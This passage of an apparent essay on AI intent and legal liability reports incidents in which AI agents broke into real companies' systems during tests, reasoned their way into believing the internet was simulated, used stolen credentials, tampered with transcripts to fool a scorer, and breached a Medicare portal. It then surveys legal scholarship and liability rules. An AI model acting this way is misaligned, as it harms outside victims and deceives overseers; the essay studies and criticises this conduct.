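All three models were pursuing the flag, and Anthropic reports no sign that any of them had a goal of its own. It is difficult to establish what they believed was real. If a model believed that a company was fictional, it intended to break into a computer, but not a real victim's computer. Whether that mistake was reasonable is a separate question, and the false instructions make it more reasonable.

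Opus 4.7 has the weakest excuse, because in all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real and still carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere in the same account, Anthropic writes as if this were the explanation whenever a model recognised a real system and continued, which would cover all four runs. The discrepancy matters because a model that thought it had permission misunderstood the rules of the test, while one that continued without that belief knowingly attacked a company outside it.

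Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It put a lot of effort into getting an account to publish the package, including several failed attempts to obtain money for a phone number. When strangers' computers began to install the package, it assumed they were scripted parts of the test. One of the computers belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 hadn't known about, and Mythos 5 used the company's login details to get further into the company's systems.

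A person who did this might be reckless or merely foolish, depending on whether he still suspected that the internet was real. The text shows that Mythos 5 considered the danger, but not whether it sincerely believed the conclusion it then reached. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. By 31 August, it had also named two alignment problems: recklessness, or a willingness to do real harm for the sake of a narrow task, and *motivated reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence so that it can keep believing what suits the task.

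The later view seems better supported. The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached one. An accidental connection also can't explain a case that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic was judging its own products in both assessments, and it was planning an independent review by METR.

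Investigators could test for motivated reasoning by showing Mythos 5 the same evidence about its surroundings, without a task that depends on the answer, and asking whether the internet is real. If it usually answers yes in that test but usually concludes that it is in a simulation when the flag is at stake, the task is probably biasing its judgement. If it makes the same mistake in both cases, it is just bad at telling the real internet from a simulation, and better evidence or clearer instructions might be enough to fix the problem. Anthropic was already rerunning the models with targeted changes to their environment and examining their internal states, but it had not yet established how far the models had realised that they were online, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

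It is encouraging that the research model stopped, but this was a single run, and by then the model had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. The three models also faced different scenarios, so they may have behaved differently partly because they saw different evidence. Anthropic warns against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison between older and newer models.

Anthropic ran a controlled comparison to investigate where such behaviour comes from. It trained a large model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then put it through simulated incidents, some modelled on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated confinement and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding an agent for cheating can make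 it willing to harm outsiders for a better score. It is weaker evidence about the real break-ins, because the researchers deliberately chose flawed environments and used another language model to simulate the computers under attack. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws contributed to its own incidents, but doesn't claim that they were the only cause.

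## Deciding whose intent and whose care counts in law

Suppose cars from three companies all follow driver A's policy and aim at pedestrians. The first company rewarded collisions in training so that a customer could use the car as a weapon. The second used a faulty simulator that rewarded the car for touching people, and never tested the car near a crossing. The third trained and tested its car properly, but a thief later replaced the software. All three cars have an intention quotient of 1 and would drive straight at the pedestrian in the empty-lane test. But the first company intended the harm, the second was careless, and the third may have done nothing wrong.

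A finding about the car therefore doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the crash. Legal scholars disagree about what courts should do with it. Some would judge only what people did, others would treat the car's aims as evidence about its maker, and a few have considered holding the system itself culpable.

### Judging people by objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that rules that depend on intention could leave nobody liable for harm done by AI programs, because current programs don't have intentions in the way people do. They want courts to use objective standards instead, as courts already do in negligence cases.

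They compare a program to an agent in the legal sense, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. A principal can be liable for what the agent does on their behalf, and for training or supervising the agent badly. They argue that, in general, replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a taxi company has to pay when its human driver speeds past a school and hits a child, it should also have to pay when its software does the same.

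Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that there is no reason to give a program the benefit of a subjective test, which asks about a defendant's actual state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood he was putting people in fear, because it worried that the law would discourage lawful speech without this requirement. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be discouraged from speaking. The argument is convincing for the program but less so for its makers, who do respond to the threat of liability and might block useful answers to be safe.

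If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a possibly defective product. A court would ask whether the designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model and filtered its output. Human intent would still matter. Someone who prompts a model to produce defamatory claims about a public figure, and then publishes them, acts with actual malice.

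They also propose that, where the law requires an intention, courts should presume that a program intends the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of its actions. This is harder to accept. The tort rule they cite is much narrower, covering only consequences that the actor knows to be certain or substantially certain. Driver B brakes for every pedestrian, but its collisions are foreseeable, so the presumption would count them as intended, as it would A's. The presumption repeats the reasoning of *DPP v Smith*, which English law abandoned.

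The presumption would do little harm if it only made a company pay for damage it should have prevented. It would be more troubling where intent increases the penalty. In US copyright law, for example, damages for a "willful" infringement can reach $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin ask there whether the people who designed and used the program acted reasonably, instead of applying the presumption.

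### The agent's aims as evidence about its maker

Cano Córdoba and colleagues take the second position, assuming that makers of intentionally harmful agents should face a higher standard of accountability. One argument for this is that a hostile car is more dangerous than a hurried one with the same record, because it will pass up a safe route to hit somebody. Another is that a simple test can reveal the problem, so a company that missed it probably skipped a basic precaution.

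But holding every maker of a hostile car to a higher standard would treat a company that built a weapon the same as one whose software was replaced by a thief. Going easier on a company that knowingly sold a hurried car would also be odd, since that car hits just as many people at the crossing. And if evidence of a car's aims could increase a company's liability, the company would have a reason not to look for it.

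The law partly addresses that last problem. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat *wilful blindness*, deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact, as equivalent to knowing it. He thinks a general definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what their algorithm intended.

Ashton also finds a gap in the rules on accessories. A person who helps or encourages someone to commit a crime can share the guilt only if the other person commits one. A self-driving car can't commit a crime, so an owner who knows his car will probably run someone down isn't an accessory. Unless he intended the harm himself, prosecutors would need an offence based on his own conduct, such as his recklessness in letting the car drive.

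The car's aims are therefore most useful as a reason for investigators to ask what the company rewarded in training, which tests it ran and who read the results. Those questions would lead them to the faulty simulator at the second company and to the thief in the third case.

### Punishing the system

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider what they call hard AI crimes, for which no person is criminally to blame. They argue that convicting the AI system would publicly condemn what happened, which might matter to the victims, and that developers might take more care if a court could destroy a valuable system.

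Abbott and Sarch respond to the objection that a program has no guilty mind by noting that the law already attributes employees' mental states to companies in order to convict them, and that some offences require no mental state. They also suggest that a system could be culpable in a functional sense if it gathers information, uses it to choose among options, and acts in a way that shows too little regard for interests the law protects. The hostile car would be a good candidate because it detects the empty lane but does not use it.

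They nevertheless decide against punishing AI. They think more modest changes, including new criminal duties for the people responsible for a system and wider civil liability, would deal with most of the problem and have fewer drawbacks. This seems right, because punishing an AI deters only through people who would lose something as a result, and a court can usually threaten those people directly.

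An AI agent may also differ from a company in having no identifiable person who acts for it. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace these people. Making an AI agent a legal person wouldn't supply such an officeholder. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient.

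In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a middle position. They separate whether a system is a legal person from how the law attributes intent and responsibility. Under their approach, a court would use a list of factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay would then attribute the conduct to identifiable people or institutions, such as developers, deployers and users.

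Unlike a general presumption of intent, this approach lets a court consider evidence. Gervais and Nay draw on experiments in which agents persist with goals and form new strategies, and a scenario like the empty lane could provide similar evidence about a car. But the court would still need a reason to attribute the car's intent to one company in particular, since the same evidence applies equally to all three makers.

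An agent's intent may also matter when developers are designing it, before it has caused any harm. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Many of those laws depend on a person's state of mind, so an engineer who wants an agent to refuse to commit fraud has to decide what would count as intending to deceive.

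### The black-box argument

Yavar Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests for intent and causation can fail when an AI system is opaque. Suppose a company tells a trading program only to make money, and the program learns to manipulate prices. The company didn't ask for manipulation, and if nobody can tell how the program makes decisions, the company's instructions are weak evidence of what anyone intended. Causation is also hard to establish, because courts often limit liability to harms that were reasonably foreseeable, and the company can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program would learn.

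Bathaee proposes a sliding scale based on how transparent an AI system is and how closely people supervise it. Under his proposal, the less a company understands or supervises its program, the more readily a court should hold the company responsible for the result. He favours this over strict liability for everything AI does and over general rules requiring transparency.

Bathaee's argument about intent proves less than it seems to. People are opaque too, and courts infer their intentions from what they do and say. Investigators can also rerun a program in thousands of altered situations, which nobody can do with a human defendant. The tests at the crossing require the car's choices but not an explanation of its network. These tests can't reveal the company's intention, which is Bathaee's main concern. Investigators have to find that in the company's instructions, emails and test results.

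On causation, whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. Perhaps nobody foresaw the exact trick that the trading program would learn, but a company could easily foresee that a program rewarded only for profit might break market rules. Courts would still have trouble with a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. Lawmakers can decide in advance who should bear that loss.

### Where a defect is enough

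Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026.

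Under this rule, a pedestrian hit by the hurried car wouldn't need to find out what it was aiming at or what its maker knew. A car that hits people on 72 per cent of approaches is obviously less safe than the public can expect. A claim over driver B's car would be less clear-cut, because a court would have to decide whether the public can expect a car to also slow down before the crossing.

The Directive also helps claimants who can't see inside a product. Under Article 9, if a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

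- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In practice, the presumptions answer much of Bathaee's argument about causation, because a maker that can't explain its own car may be unable to rebut them and so lose the case.

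Makers keep some defences, including that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this one. The company whose software was replaced could argue that the car was safe when sold, but it might still lose if poor security had let the thief in.

Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to private property and the destruction of private data. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't use the Directive to recover the cost of the July break-in. It would need another claim, which might depend on fault.

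The EU had also planned to make fault claims easier. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs these claims. A claimant may therefore have to prove how a company's carelessness led to a particular decision by its software.

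California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The maker of the hurried car can't defend itself by saying that the car chose to accelerate, but in a negligence claim the pedestrian still has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care.

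| Type of case | What the other side must prove about the maker | How the car's aims could matter |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | The maker's car had a defect that caused the damage | A car that aims at people is clearly defective |
| Negligence | The maker failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm | They may show what a reasonable test would have found |
| Crime of recklessness | A person at the company was aware of an unjustifiable risk and took it | Test results may show what that person knew |
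| Crime of intent | A person at the company aimed at the harm, or in some cases knew it was virtually certain | They are a reason to examine what that person asked for |

### Whom people blame

Jurors may attribute guilt to a robot even if the law doesn't. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story about an agent that knowingly risks causing substantial harm. Depending on the version, the agent was a person, a group such as a company, or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or didn't.

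Participants attributed fairly similar mental states, including recklessness, to the three kinds of agent, and gave fairly similar ratings for blame and for how wrong the action was. Stuart and Kneer considered that people might mean only that the robot "knew" in a figurative sense, but participants were mostly unwilling to choose that weaker description when it was offered.

People also blamed the robot *less* when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that, once someone is hurt, people may sense that blaming a robot would let the responsible humans escape blame. This explanation is reassuring if true, but the result is surprising, comes from a single kind of story, and could have other explanations.

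*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Gabriel Lima and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. People wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to them. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved, and they didn't want the agents to own assets, without which they would be hard to fine. The first finding gives some support to Abbott and Sarch's argument that a conviction might satisfy victims, but the others give it very little.

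When a human and a machine share control of a car, blame can shift to the human. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. In the Tempe crash, the operator was distracted and the system was also badly designed, so a jury might have paid too little attention to the design.

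### The Medicare portal

In 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee examined a case in which the developer's conduct mattered more than the agent's aims. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

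| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |

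(The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and described the breach as accidental. It may well have been accidental on OpenAI's part, since the company had asked only for research, but the word poorly describes what the agent did. The agent seems to have broken in to get data for its task. Under Ward and colleagues' test, the break-in was an intended means if the agent would have left the portal alone had it already had the data.

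Much of the criticism concerned the delay. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This might justify waiting a few days, but OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after recording the incident. A short warning would have taken almost no effort, and Services Australia could have started fixing the vulnerability a month earlier. Kwon accepted that the company should have told those affected much sooner, and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

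OpenAI also sent its email to an address meant for tips from the public. Kwon explained that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The government caused some of the later delay. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the message, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

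OpenAI's conduct before and after it learned of the breach should be judged differently. Before August, the company apparently didn't know about the breach, so the question is whether reasonable monitoring would have caught it. After that, it knew and chose to wait, but it had no clear legal duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

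On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. Officials will consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious harm of this kind, and companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties. The review itself creates no duty to report (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

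Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't show that there was no offence, so the claim that the agent broke no law needs better support.

A failure-to-prevent offence would focus on the company's precautions instead of the agent's mind, but it could be awkward to draft. In Britain, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery if someone associated with it pays a bribe, and the prosecution has to prove that underlying offence. An AI agent can't commit an offence, which is the same gap that Ashton found in the rules on accessories. Australian lawmakers could define the forbidden result, such as unauthorised access to a computer, without requiring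 any state of mind. Otherwise they would need to define what it means for an agent to intend something.

### Records for an inquiry

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, divide holding someone to account into three phases, following earlier work on public administration. First, the party under scrutiny gives an account of what it did. The other side then questions the account and asks for more information, and finally reaches a judgement and decides on any sanction. They also discuss remedies other than punishment, such as correcting the error, paying compensation and preventing a repeat.

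An account that can survive questioning needs more than a log of the agent's actions. The questions in a harm inquiry call for at least these records:

| Record | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| The exact software version, settings and available tools | Whether they are testing the agent that caused the harm |
| What the agent detected or read, with times | What it could have known |
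| Its instructions and permissions | What its operator asked for and allowed |
| Its actions, its predictions and any written reasoning | Whether the harm was an aim, a means or a side effect |
| Rewards and test results from training | Whether the makers encouraged the behaviour or could have foreseen it |
| Warnings, and who received them | When people knew enough to act |

Cranefield and Oren are interested in agents that take part in this process by explaining their actions to other agents and asking for explanations in return. They note that such an agent may have to decide what information to preserve, which could help when it knows which of its observations mattered. But the agent shouldn't control the only copy, because some agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with their own transcripts to fool the scorer. A separate system should keep a record of the agent's actions that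 the agent can't edit.

Companies also have to be able to search the records they keep. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day, and its review of agent testing went back to November 2025. It had presumably held the record of the Medicare breach since June but didn't find it until August. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. When an agent got into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI notified the state within 48 hours.
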